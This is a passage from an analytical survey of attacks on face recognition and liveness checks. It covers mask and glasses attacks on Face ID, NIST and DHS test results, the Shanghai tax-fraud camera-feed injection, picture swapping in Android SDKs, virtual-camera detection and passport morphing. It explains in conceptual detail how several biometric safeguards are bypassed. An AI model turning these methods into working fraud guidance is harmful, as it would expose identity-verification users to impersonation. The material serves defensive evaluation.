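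Two years before Kneron failed to fool Face ID, the Vietnamese security firm Bkav published a video of a mask unlocking an iPhone X through the same system. The video appeared in November 2017, a week after the phone went on sale. The mask had the shape of the owner's face, but its eyes were flat printed images. Bkav (2017) put the cost at about $150 and suggested that the mask worked because Apple had trained Face ID to tell real faces from complete masks, so something between the two could fool it. Bkav was guessing, since it could observe the software only from outside.

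Bkav's vice president then demonstrated the mask several times for Reuters, and it seemed to work each time. But he declined to enrol his face again and try the mask on the newly set-up phone, saying that the mask and phone had to be at precise angles and that refining the mask could take up to nine hours, according to the Reuters report in Fortune, *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017).

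The refusal matters because Face ID adds new captures of the owner to its stored data over time. If the phone had added features of the mask to that data, the mask would unlock it more easily. Bkav said it never entered the passcode while making the mask, a precaution meant to rule this out. Face ID also requires the passcode after five failed matches, so a thief could not spend nine hours adjusting a mask in front of a stolen phone. Bkav replied that its work was a proof of concept and that attempt limits would matter only in a real attack.

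Later that month, Bkav announced a second mask, which cost about $200, and released a video in which it enrolled the owner's face and then immediately unlocked the phone with the mask. This appears to answer the objection about learning. But the evidence is again Bkav's own video, and the company also makes smartphones and used the announcement to recommend fingerprints over Face ID.

Specialists differed over how seriously to take the mask attacks. Nobody had independently confirmed that the first mask worked. The security writer Bruce Schneier had no doubt that it did, but saw no cause for alarm (Schneier 2017, *Apple FaceID Hacked*). Marc Rogers of the security company Cloudflare said that, if the claim was true, the most surprising part was that printed eyes had been enough (NPR 2017, *Security Firm Says Extremely Creepy Mask Cracks iPhone X's Face ID*). Two years later, Chen and colleagues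 noted that the attack needs three-dimensional data about the victim and had proved hard to reproduce. Bkav probably did unlock an iPhone with a mask of a cooperative employee, but that is far from showing that a thief could do the same to a stranger.

Even by Bkav's account, Face ID was much harder to fool than the webcam log-ins on several makers' laptops, which the firm had beaten around 2008 with only flat pictures of a face. RealAI's claim to have unlocked 19 Android phones but not an iPhone 11 suggests a similar gap between phones. Apple's often-quoted one-in-a-million figure is a false match rate, so it does not measure resistance to masks.

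### Unlocking a phone with its sleeping owner

Tencent's researchers tried to get past Face ID by using the owner's real face while the owner slept, so that they would not need a copy of it.

A sleeping owner's face passes most of the checks because it matches the enrolled face, has the right shape and looks like skin in infrared. Apple therefore added attention detection, which confirms that the user's eyes are directed at the phone. An attacker cannot open the owner's eyes without waking him, and a convincing three-dimensional eye is difficult to make.

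Chen and colleagues found that the phone's attention check was less strict when it detected glasses. Lenses interfere with depth measurement around the eyes, and Apple wanted people who wear glasses to be able to unlock their phones. According to the researchers, the system then stopped extracting three-dimensional information from the eye area and relied on a much simpler flat representation of an open eye looking ahead. They altered an ordinary pair of glasses to present that representation and put them on the victim, so the phone had a real face to match and a false sign of attention. Unlike the printed frames of 2016, these glasses carried no pattern computed against a recognition model and did not change whose face the phone recognised.

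According to the slides, the attack works on any victim with a high success rate, at low cost and in under two minutes. They don't include the number of people tested or attempts made, and an attacker would still have to put glasses on a sleeping person without waking them. A stranger would seldom have the opportunity, but a partner, a housemate or anyone else alone with an unconscious person might, and they wouldn't need a photograph of the victim or the passcode.

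Chen and colleagues saw the glasses as one case of a wider problem. Designers relax a check in conditions where it would reject too many genuine users, such as dim light or bright sun, and an attacker can create those conditions on purpose. The average error rate can be low even when a system often fails in one such condition or against one kind of fake. To counter the glasses, the researchers proposed checking the eye area for signs of a flat picture and comparing depth. In the same talk, they demonstrated false video feeds, which bypass the camera.

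### Eighty-two algorithms and nine kinds of fake

Individual demonstrations don't show how well liveness detection works in general. In September 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that has long tested face recognition, published a large comparison, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). NIST ran 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. Of the nine types of attack, NIST described only those that several developers detected well, and kept the others secret so that developers could not tune their software to them.

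The team set each algorithm's threshold in two ways. One threshold rejected 1% of genuine images, which suits an airport gate that cannot turn away many honest travellers, and the team counted the attacks it missed. The other missed 1% of attacks, which suits a bank, and the team counted the genuine images it rejected. The table gives the best result by any algorithm on still images of attempted impersonation.

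| Attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images are rejected | Genuine images rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

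These figures overstate the performance a customer is likely to get, because the best results in different rows come from different algorithms and a customer usually buys only one. Mei Ngan said in a NIST summary that some developers' software caught two or three types but none caught them all. The silicone-mask result of no misses also rests on only 207 images. If those were independent attempts, the true miss rate could still be a little over 1%.

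The first two rows come from the same pictures. When Ngan and colleagues cropped the photographs to remove the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it, every algorithm did worse, some much worse. Much of the software had evidently been using these surroundings to recognise a held-up picture, and although they are useful clues for an ordinary photograph, they are not evidence about the face.

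Evasion was harder to detect. Only 27 algorithms attempted to detect it, and on one undisclosed type of evasion the best of them missed 62% of attacks when rejecting 1% of genuine images. Many algorithms did better with a video than with a single frame. Adding the scores of four good algorithms also worked better than using the best single algorithm for every kind of impersonation, which suggests that the four made different mistakes.

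NIST tested only software that works on stored colour images and video. It left out depth sensors, infrared, prompted actions and injection attacks, so the results are of little use for judging Face ID. They apply more directly to a service that receives pictures from cameras it does not control, such as a passport office that accepts photographs taken in shops.

### Tests with people and phones

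The closest successors to NIST's comparison were tests with people and real phones, which the Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security ran at a facility in Maryland. The first covered six active liveness systems, which mostly ask the user to do something, and 15 passive ones, which do not. Staff recruited 660 people and carried out more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

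Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system accepted 2% of the screens and printouts, the same trick that had opened the parcel lockers, but one system accepted 88%.

The median active system passed genuine users 85% of the time, and the worst passed them 41% of the time. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users. Error rates with active systems were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. The model of phone affected both usability and security, so a supplier's result on one phone may not hold on a customer's phone.

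A second round, which the directorate planned for 2025, set targets for both kinds of error. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. That passive system, from the American company Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Among the active systems, one from Idemia Public Security missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took an average of 23 seconds per transaction. Another active system stopped every attack but rejected slightly more than the 5% of genuine users allowed.

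Eight of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for accepting genuine users, so most had been set, or built, to favour convenience.

### A reflection between face and camera

A recent experiment adds a false face that is neither paper, screen nor mask. Pepper's ghost is a theatrical illusion from the nineteenth century in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden, brightly lit figure, so that the audience sees a phantom on stage. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, put glass between a camera and a face so that it reflected a second face from a display. The camera then recorded a mixture:

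captured image = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × target's face

R is the share of light that the glass reflects. R is small for plain glass, so the target's picture must be many times brighter than the attacker's face to contribute equally. The mixture resembles a morph, but it forms before the light reaches the camera.

The pair tested the illusion on 100 identities and reported that it got past face matchers, liveness detectors and morph detectors. With the illusion at full strength, three liveness detectors accepted between 79.5% and 94.5% of the frames as live. These rates are weaker evidence of a serious failure than they seem, because no living person took part in the tests. The researchers used a photograph on a laptop screen as the attacker's face to make the tests repeatable.

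Even without the reflection, the three detectors accepted that photograph as live in about 90% to 95% of frames. They missed a face on a screen, the kind of attack that the best systems in NIST's comparison caught every time. Adding the reflection made two of the detectors less likely to accept the photograph and left the third almost unchanged. The experiment shows that these detectors were weak, but gives little evidence that the illusion defeats liveness detection. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that testing human subjects would not have changed their conclusions. That is hard to accept given their baseline, because a live face would differ from the laptop in exactly the respects that a liveness detector measures.

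The impersonation results are also weaker than the headline figure of 32.75%, the share of frames that one matcher accepted as somebody else. Most of those frames matched a third person who had not contributed to the picture. Across five matchers, at most 9.3% of frames matched the intended target, at a threshold loose enough to accept 5% of ordinary strangers. At a 1% false match rate, the maximum was 7.26%. Banks and phones use far stricter thresholds, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not test.

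The risk grows if a system needs only one matching frame from a longer recording. The matcher with the 7.26% result accepted at least one frame as the target in 27 of the 100 videos. The paper suggests that some three-dimensional sensors could be fooled too, but its tests included no camera that measures depth with projected light.

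## The Shanghai tax invoice fraud: replacing the camera feed

Most of the attacks described so far put something false in front of a working camera. In Shanghai, offenders passed a government face check using a phone whose camera never switched on. Prosecutors in the city's Hongkou district charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, and announced the case in January 2021. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* relays the prosecutors' account from a fuller report that the Xinhua Daily Telegraph published in March 2021.

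The pair had been operating since 2018. They bought high-definition photographs of other people, and their personal details, from an online black market. An app turned each photograph into a video in which the face nodded, shook, blinked and opened its mouth, movements that liveness checks typically require. They then went through the tax platform's face check on a specially prepared phone. When the platform tried to film the user, the phone's camera did not start, and the platform received the video instead.

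Once the group had passed as somebody else, it could issue false tax invoices through a shell company. Chinese officials use tax invoices to track payments and detect tax evasion. A business that buys a false one can claim an expense it never had and pay less tax.

The false video entered at point 2 of the eight attack points, the channel between the camera and the recognition model. The matcher worked correctly, because the photographs showed the people whose identities the group was using. The video also contained the movements required by the liveness check. Evidently, nothing in the system verified that the video came from the camera.

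Prosecutors later described what appears to be the same case at a press conference, without naming the defendants. Yuan (2021), in *Hongkou Procuratorate Reports a New Type of Personal Information Crime*, an article in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, adds that the defendants had used the same method to help others get past face checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. If so, they were suppliers to the invoice sellers as much as tax fraudsters. They faced punishment for infringing citizens' personal information.

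### What the US$76.2 million counts

Prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), which is the total written on them. The sellers' fees and the tax the treasury lost when buyers used the invoices would each have been a fraction of that amount. The South China Morning Post reported only that the group made "millions of yuan".

Several later accounts treat the figure as the amount stolen. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the pair fraudulently collected $77 million, and *AI Security Case Study* calls the case a theft of that amount from a government organisation. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* repeats the claim that criminals stole $70 million. MITRE's fact sheet lists $77 million in losses, which is presumably the same figure.

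AVID also files the case under adversarial examples, although the attack involved no computed pattern. An engineer misled by this label might spend money hardening the recognition model, which had worked correctly.

### Why a liveness check has little to find

A detector trained to spot paper, screens and masks depends on the traces that appear when a camera films a copy of a face. Chen and colleagues, the Tencent researchers who fooled Face ID with altered glasses, pointed out in the same 2019 talk that an injected file lacks these traces because the camera never films it. The file also doesn't show a paper edge or a hand holding a tablet.

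A second check on the server does not help much if it looks for the same things as the first. *The Living Dead*, a 2023 study by Wang, Luo and Lau from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, noted that some services re-examine the submitted picture for signs that it is a scanned photograph. The attacker has the original image file and does not need to scan anything, so there are no such signs to find.

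Marks of editing may remain, such as distortions around a mouth that software has opened. A detector can learn to find these, but it needs to train on realistic forgeries. According to Biometric Update, Stephanie Schuckers said at the FIDO Alliance's 2026 conference that most of the videos in the standard training sets did not match the person they were supposed to imitate. A face matcher would have rejected those videos anyway. Her laboratory also tested face-swap apps. One app's output matched its target in every frame, while another's looked convincing at a glance but could not follow the user's movements and matched in none.

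Presentation attack detection still gives some protection. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) note that an attacker must both get a forgery into the channel and make it good enough to pass the liveness check. The Shanghai attackers did both, using videos made by animating still photographs.

### Posing as the camera

Chris Allgrove's three entry points for false data are the camera feed, the app or device, and the connection between the app and the remote service. The Shanghai fraud used the camera feed, where another video source replaces the camera and the app receives the false video as it would receive video from the camera.

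Chen and colleagues showed in 2019 that a hardware device can replace a phone's camera feed. Their device sent a computer's video output to the phone over the connection that the phone's own camera normally uses. Because this was a real phone running unaltered software, there was nothing to detect with checks for tampering or for emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer. The team could generate video on demand to respond to a prompt to nod or blink.

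Chen and colleagues also noted that apps usually disable face log-in on a new phone, so a remote attacker would have to make his own phone pass for the victim's, using identifying data that a malicious app had stolen from it. This protects existing accounts but not the opening of new ones, because every new customer's phone is new to the bank. They demonstrated the video injection but gave no success rate. The Shanghai group had been operating since the year before.

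In December 2025, MITRE added a second camera case to its ATLAS catalogue, alongside the Shanghai one. It came from the red team at iProov, a company that sells face verification. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how the team gathered pictures and identity data from public sources, put a target's face on a tester's live video, and fed the result into the identity check of a financial app on an Android phone. The tester's own movements drove the false face, so the tester could react to prompts, whereas the Shanghai group prepared its videos in advance. The phone still had the manufacturer's restrictions in place, so a basic check for a modified device would have found nothing wrong.

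The exercise took place in a test environment. PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification*, a copy of the ATLAS record, ends with the financial harm that the researchers "could then have caused". Mitchell does not identify the financial app or say how many attempts were made. The case is good evidence that the method can work on an unmodified phone. However, iProov sells protection against this method, and one success in its own test does not show how many banks are vulnerable.

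### Swapping the picture inside the app

An attacker can also let the real camera run and replace its picture afterwards. Wang and colleagues examined 18 Android face recognition kits, which are ready-made software packages that companies build into their apps, and found that 11 had an insecure design or implementation. They assumed that the attacker has a photograph of the victim and complete control of his own phone, so he can interfere with anything the app does there.

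The weakness comes from dividing the verification between the phone and a remote service. A whole video has a hundred frames or more, so it is slow to send on a poor connection, and a user who gets one movement wrong may have to start again. Most mobile apps therefore run some or all of the liveness check on the phone and send only one to three pictures for the remaining checks. An attacker can get past the liveness check without a deepfake, by using his own face or weakening the check, and then replace the picture the app is about to send with the victim's photograph.

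Several kits made this easy. Some let the phone set how strictly the liveness check judged movements or which movements it required, and a few accepted an empty list of movements. Some encrypted the result but left the picture where the attacker could swap it, or did not tie the picture to the result, so the server received a genuine pass with somebody else's face. A secure design has to prove that the picture used for matching is the one that passed the liveness check.

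Wang and colleagues then scanned app markets to find which apps used the kits. Financial apps were the most common, and most of them contained an insecure kit. One kit returned an encrypted result for its maker's server to verify, but another company used the kit insecurely in software that connected financial apps to a banking service. The researchers blamed both companies. They did not measure how often criminals exploited such flaws, but they cite the tax fraud and a 2019 case in which two young men opened 76 fake accounts at a bank.

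Carta, a video injection researcher quoted in Biometric Update's article on the standard, says that replacing data on its way to the remote service is usually harder than replacing the camera. If it works, though, the service processes the false data as if it came from the real camera. Encrypting the connection keeps outsiders from altering the data, but in these attacks the attacker is the customer, who controls one end of the connection.

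### Checking the phone and its camera

Device attestation lets a server check that a phone is genuine and that nobody has modified its software. A secure chip in the phone signs a statement confirming both, using a secret key that apps cannot copy, and the server checks the signature. This should stop many emulators and altered phones, although Allgrove told the 2026 conference that emulators already "mostly don't work" against current detection systems.

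Attestation does not establish that the picture came from the camera. The iProov team used an ordinary phone, and Tencent's device sat outside the software that an attestation would describe. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed that the phone authenticate the camera itself, which only manufacturers can arrange. Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, points out in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that web pages are a further problem because they can access less information about a device than an app can.

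In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect virtual cameras, which are software posing as real cameras, from a web page without examining the picture. Their program requests unusual picture sizes and frame rates, then records what the browser reports, what actually arrives and how long each change takes. A real camera has to adjust its hardware, which often causes a delay. A virtual camera may respond almost at once or report a change it has not made. In one pair of sessions, the real camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one over four of the six changes in picture size.

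Cameras and browsers vary too much for any one of these signs to be reliable, so the researchers, who work for the identity verification company Verigram, trained models on combinations of them, using 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. They ignored the camera's reported name because most attackers had hidden or disguised it.

Given a random attack and a random genuine session, the models ranked the attack as more suspicious over 90% of the time. To use the models, however, a service has to choose a threshold. The last column of the table applies the published rates to 10,000 hypothetical applicants, 100 of them attackers.

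| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected | Genuine users rejected out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 1,445 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 6,762 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 9,078 |

Even at the mildest setting, the system would reject 1,445 honest applicants while stopping 90 attackers, so about 94% of the people it rejected would be honest. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call their false alarm rate low, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Their advice to use the mild setting as one layer among several is more reasonable, if a suspicious result leads to another check rather than a refusal. They also say that more training data gave noticeably better results, but they publish no figures for this.

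Attacks made up 225 of the 234 sessions on Linux computers but only about 4% of those on Android phones, so the models could have gained accuracy by recognising the type of machine rather than the attack. They also detect only virtual camera software, not pictures swapped after capture. An attacker who knew about the test could falsify his camera's responses. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues think that this would take more effort than it was worth, but the Shanghai group had already put effort into buying identities, animating faces and preparing a phone.

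### Light reflected from the eye

Another defence makes the picture depend on something the attacker cannot know in advance. In the method Schuckers presented in 2026, the user's screen shows a series of shapes in random order while the camera films the face. The software checks that the eye reflects the same shapes in the same order.

A ready-made video like those in Shanghai would fail, since its maker could not have known the sequence of shapes. A live face swap would have to draw each shape's reflection in the eye as it appeared on the screen. Schuckers says this "really raises the bar", which is plausible, but the conference report gives no error rates for attackers or genuine users. Glasses, bright sunlight or a poor front camera might well hide the reflections. The method also fails against the flaw Wang and colleagues found if the app sends a different picture to the matcher after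 the eye check.

### Rules for testing

The international standard for testing liveness detection covers only what an attacker shows to the camera. When the European Committee for Standardization published CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024, no national or international standard covered injection attacks, which replace the camera feed, although agencies in France, Germany and Spain had already identified the danger. Ratha and colleagues had marked the channel behind the camera as a point of attack in 2001, and the Shanghai group had begun using it in 2018.

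The European specification separates defences against the method of injection, such as checking for a replaced camera, from defences against the instrument (the false picture or video), such as checking the image for signs of forgery. It does not cover presentation attacks, so a product needs separate tests for those. It also does not cover the evaluation of secure chips, on which attestation depends.

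CEN/TS 18099 is provisional and initially lasts three years. After two years, CEN's members are to comment on whether it should become a full European standard. The international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2025, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification*.

iProov (2026) says that its product rejected 1.3% of genuine users in an evaluation under the European specification, which allows 15%. That limit is generous. The US government's tests of liveness systems on phones allowed 5%, and the virtual camera detector would stay within the European limit at the setting that misses one attack in ten.

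NIST's guidelines for identity checks at US federal agencies have required injection defences since July 2025. Providers must use technical controls to detect threats such as virtual cameras, emulators and modified phones, and must examine all submitted images and video for signs of forgery. The guidelines recommend attestation but do not require it. When a staff member watches the check over video, the provider must also include unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face.

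NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostors get through in presentation attacks, but it sets no such limit for injected images. For those, the provider has to test its image analysis, record how many forgeries it misses and disclose the figures to organisations that rely on the service if they ask. A provider could therefore meet these requirements with a detector that misses many attacks.

Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has since turned the guidelines into criteria that an assessor can check. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* relays an announcement in which iProov says it was the first supplier to obtain independent confirmation that it met NIST's requirements, after tests that Allgrove's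 laboratory, Ingenium, completed in September 2025.

The FIDO Alliance's programme has moved more slowly on injection. It added deepfake videos to its tests in 2023, but as presentation attacks, according to the revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Version 4.1 was still in force in August 2026, according to FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation*. Version 5.0 lowers the error limits, as described earlier, and requires more test subjects at the programme's second level. These changes bring FIDO closer to NIST on ordinary matching errors. Haider says that FIDO's published requirements address injection but do not oblige an independent laboratory to attempt it. If he is right, a buyer cannot take a FIDO certificate as evidence that anyone has tried to bypass the camera.

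### How common the attacks are

Companies that sell defences often describe injection attacks as growing very fast. Andrew Newell, iProov's chief scientist, told Mitchell that the company had seen "an explosion in attack vectors" over the previous 12 months, but he gave no number. An attack vector is a method of attack, so even a number would have measured methods rather than victims. A supplier can also count only the attempts its own software detects, so its total will rise when the software improves.

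Two forecasts that circulated in 2026 are for growth in the market for detection products, not growth in attacks. Biometric Update predicts growth of 42% a year between 2026 and 2028 for deepfake fraud detection, and the research firm Goode Intelligence predicts 99% a year for injection attack detection. At 99% a year, sales would almost quadruple in two years, but that could happen because criminals had become more active, because NIST's rules now require the products, or because banks were worried.

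Reports from American banks may eventually provide a better count. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, listed a customer's use of a third-party webcam plugin during a live identity check as one sign of possible fraud. Haider notes that FinCEN also asked banks to put a fixed phrase in any suspicious activity report involving deepfakes, so that it can group the reports. These reports will cover deepfakes shown to a real camera as well as injected ones, and will miss any case a bank did not notice.

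## Passport photographs that match two people

The Shanghai group had to replace the camera's picture at every face check, but someone who gets a morph into a passport has to deceive an official only once, when applying. After that, the false image is in a genuine document, and the traveller can show their own face to a camera that has not been tampered with.

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the idea as a fairy tale. A wanted criminal sees an advertisement for cheap flights, but he would be arrested if he used his own passport. He and a friend with a clean record can blend their photographs, and the friend can apply for a passport with the result. The picture looks enough like the friend for the official to accept it, and enough like the criminal for him to use the passport.

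The attack is possible because many passport offices let applicants bring or post their own photograph, and automated border gates compare a live picture of the traveller with the image in the passport's chip. Ferrara and Franco (2022) note that several later studies confirmed that the attack works on such gates.

Watermarks, holograms and the chip's digital signature offer no protection, because the state itself made the passport. Border agencies call such a document "fraudulently obtained but genuine". In an older method, an accomplice who looked like the fraudster renewed a passport with the fraudster's photograph. With a morph, the photograph resembles both people, so the fraudster can choose from many more potential accomplices.

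### Halfway between two templates

The geometry of templates explains why one picture can match two people. Let *a* and *b* be the templates of the two faces, each scaled to length 1, and let *c* be their cosine similarity. The point halfway between them, scaled to the same length, is

m = (a + b) / |a + b|

The squared length of a + b is 1 + 1 + 2c, so the similarity between the midpoint and either face is

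cos(a, m) = (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2)

Two unrelated faces have a similarity of about 0, so the formula gives their midpoint a similarity of about √½, or 0.71, to each. At an illustrative threshold of 0.4, the midpoint easily passes as either person. For example, the toy faces A, (1, 2, 2), and C, (2, −2, 1), score 0 against each other, and their sum, (3, 0, 3), scores 0.71 against both.

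The midpoint scores higher against both faces when they resemble each other. If their similarity is 0.3, it scores 0.81 against each. More than two people can also share a picture. The common midpoint of *n* unrelated faces scores 1/√n against each of them, so at a threshold of 0.4, six people would pass but seven would not.

A real morph falls short of this ideal because morphing software blends pictures, and the template a recognition network computes from the blended picture is not the average of the two people's templates. The blend may also contain details that neither person has, such as a doubled edge around the iris, which can move its template away from both.

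The traveller's current appearance also matters, because the gate compares the passport with a fresh picture. Suppose an unaltered passport photograph of the traveller would score 0.7 against that picture, after some years of ageing and under airport lighting. If those changes are unrelated to the accomplice's face, even a perfect midpoint would score only 0.7 × 0.71, or about 0.5. That still passes a threshold of 0.4, but by a much smaller margin. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance on detecting morphs, likewise describes the scores expected when a morph is compared with one of its contributors as "high but reduced".

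A guard or passport clerk may also look at the picture and notice things that a match threshold doesn't account for. Ngan and Grother expect an alert official to spot most morphs of a man and a woman. They think morphs of two people of the same sex and similar age and race are much harder to detect, and morphs of same-sex siblings or twins are harder still.

### Better recognisers accept more morphs

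*Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) describes a "morphing attack paradox" in which more accurate recognisers accept more morphs, though one might expect better recognition to reduce this weakness.

The reason is how operators set thresholds. They usually fix the false match rate first, say at 1 in 10,000, and then want the system to reject as few genuine travellers as possible. A good recogniser gives pairs of strangers very low scores, so the operator can set the threshold far below the scores of genuine pairs and still accept travellers despite a beard, ten more years or bad lighting. But a morph scores between strangers and genuine pairs, and a system that allows for ten years of ageing may also accept a photograph that is half another person's face. The false match rate doesn't measure this risk because it covers only zero-effort impostors.

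Busch illustrates the scale of the problem with a test of four recognisers, using five live images of each person. In the test, 85% of the morphs fooled at least one recogniser with at least one image of each contributor, and 28% fooled all four with all five images. The morphs in the 28% are more dangerous because a criminal rarely knows which recogniser a gate uses or which frame it will pick. ISO/IEC 20059, a new international standard for measuring resistance to morphs, builds on this way of counting.

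Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports a 2026 talk in which Mei Ngan of NIST compared the products of five leading developers over seven years. They had become much better at recognising genuine users, but their resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all. Ngan hoped that work on telling twins apart might eventually solve the morph problem too. That would make sense, because a system that can tell twins apart has to give weight to small differences that a more tolerant system ignores.

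### What the police and the activists found

The earliest known case predates *The Magic Passport*. In 2013, German federal police found a traveller with a British e-passport that had a morphed photograph placed over the original under a film. This conventional forgery changed the printed picture but not the image in the chip, so a gate that read the chip would have compared the traveller with the rightful owner's picture.

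The first well-publicised morph in a genuine passport was a political stunt in 2018. A member of the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport with a photograph that was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. The passport office approved it. "Officials didn't mention fraud at any point," the activist told Vice, using a pseudonym shared by the whole group. Her application was part of a campaign called Mask.ID, which invited Europeans to blend their passport photographs with those of people who could not enter Europe legally.

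If the activist's account is right, an office issued a real passport with a blended photograph. The account does not show that the passport worked for two people, since Mogherini did not try to travel on it. There is no record of anyone using a Mask.ID picture to cross a border.

The best evidence of a criminal trade comes from Slovenia. According to Busch, Slovenian police reported in September 2021 that police at Ljubljana airport had detected more than 40 morphing cases in 12 months. Albanian citizens were obtaining Slovenian passports through a professional service, which also arranged a route to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw.

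Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry gave further details at a conference the next year, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). The cases seem to have begun in 2020 with several passengers on one flight, who had passed through automated gates before an alert Polish border guard caught one of them. The travellers wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000 each. At those prices, 40 customers would have paid a total of €600,000 to €1.2 million, enough to fund careful work on the pictures.

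These cases show that morphs got past both a passport office and working border gates. But Busch's figures also come from a talk by Torkar, so the evidence is one official's account, relayed by others. Neither version mentions a prosecution, and it is unclear whether anyone was tried for making the pictures or selling the passports.

Elsewhere the recorded numbers are small. iMARS, an EU-funded research project, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries, including passport offices, border posts and police forces. About half had never found a morph, and the others had found between one and five, mostly by eye, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. Some of them had recorded over a hundred cases of other kinds of photo manipulation. Busch's slides give an unsourced total of more than 1,000 reported morphing cases, which is hard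 to reconcile with the survey.

These counts give little evidence of how many morphs are in circulation, because a successful morph produces a match at the gate and the traveller walks on. Ngan and Grother call the prevalence unknown and hard to estimate without technical means of detection. They attribute the known cases to traditional border and immigration work, although this fits poorly with the Peng! passport, which the activists publicised themselves.

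An agency that has a suspect photograph may still be unable to confirm that it was morphed. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince showed images that Australia's Department of Home Affairs had received through a phone app for travel authorisations. Several showed the same man in a yellow shirt, with the inner part of his face replaced each time by that of a different traveller. Prince suspected that whoever submitted the images wanted them to pass the app's quality checks and still match the traveller's passport. He thought the signs of morphing were clear, but his department could not be certain without the original photographs.

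### Looking for traces in a single picture

A passport office that receives a photograph by post often has nothing to compare it with. Single-image morph detection software is made for this situation and searches the photograph for signs of blending. These include anatomically impossible features, skin texture that changes from one area to the next, and smudges around the iris, nostrils and lips.

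Some detectors examine noise that people cannot see. The cells of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity to light, and these differences leave a faint, regular pattern in each photograph. To make a morph, software has to shift and stretch two pictures until the eyes and mouths line up, then average them. This disturbs the pattern, and a detector can measure the disturbance.

These traces depend on the software that made the morph, though, so another program may leave different ones. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when their thresholds were set to wrongly flag 1 genuine photograph in 100. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% in one set of pictures made with techniques that Bologna researchers had also developed.

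Printing and scanning also made detection harder, because both blur the fine traces that morphing leaves. Applicants in many countries post paper photographs, which the passport office then scans. Most detectors in the 2020 tests labelled nearly all scanned photographs as morphs, including genuine ones. The Bologna detector's miss rate rose by 49% on scanned copies of morphs it had caught as digital files.

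Single-image detectors have improved since then, but not on unfamiliar types of morph. Ngan and Grother wrote in 2025 that the detectors work well on morphs made with a program they were trained on, but that their accuracy on types they have not seen is "often very poor". NIST keeps adding new types to its tests, recently including two that use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. A criminal who wants to avoid detection can use a newer program than those used to train the detector.

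Human examiners also struggle when they have only a single picture. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's police directorate told the 2022 conference that examiners' performance varied greatly and that those who took longer did little or no better. Practice seemed to help, and the Norwegian ID Centre now offers governments a training course.

### Comparing with a trusted picture

Differential morph detection compares the passport photograph with a picture the border gate has just taken. The software computes a template from each picture and passes both to a classifier, which has learned to distinguish genuine pairs from pairs made up of a morph and one of its contributors. Ageing and lighting alter a template in familiar ways, whereas morphing moves it towards another person's template.

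The toy faces show how much information the second picture adds. The plain average of A and C is (1.5, 0, 1.5). If C turns up at the gate with that template in his passport, doubling it and subtracting his own gives

(3, 0, 3) − (2, −2, 1) = (1, 2, 2)

which is A, the accomplice who applied for the passport. Real pictures do not come apart so neatly. Recovering the original faces from a morph is called demorphing, and NIST has added it to its tests, according to NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the web page for the evaluation.

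Differential detectors rely on identity rather than on traces of a particular program, so they work better on new kinds of morph. Ngan and Grother found that the accuracy of these detectors was more consistent across all the methods NIST tested, including those it keeps secret. The best detector of 2020 missed at most 16% of morphs in six sets of pictures, but only at a setting that also flagged 1 genuine traveller in 10. In her 2026 talk, Ngan said one leading detector now catches roughly 72% of morphs while flagging 1 genuine traveller in 100.

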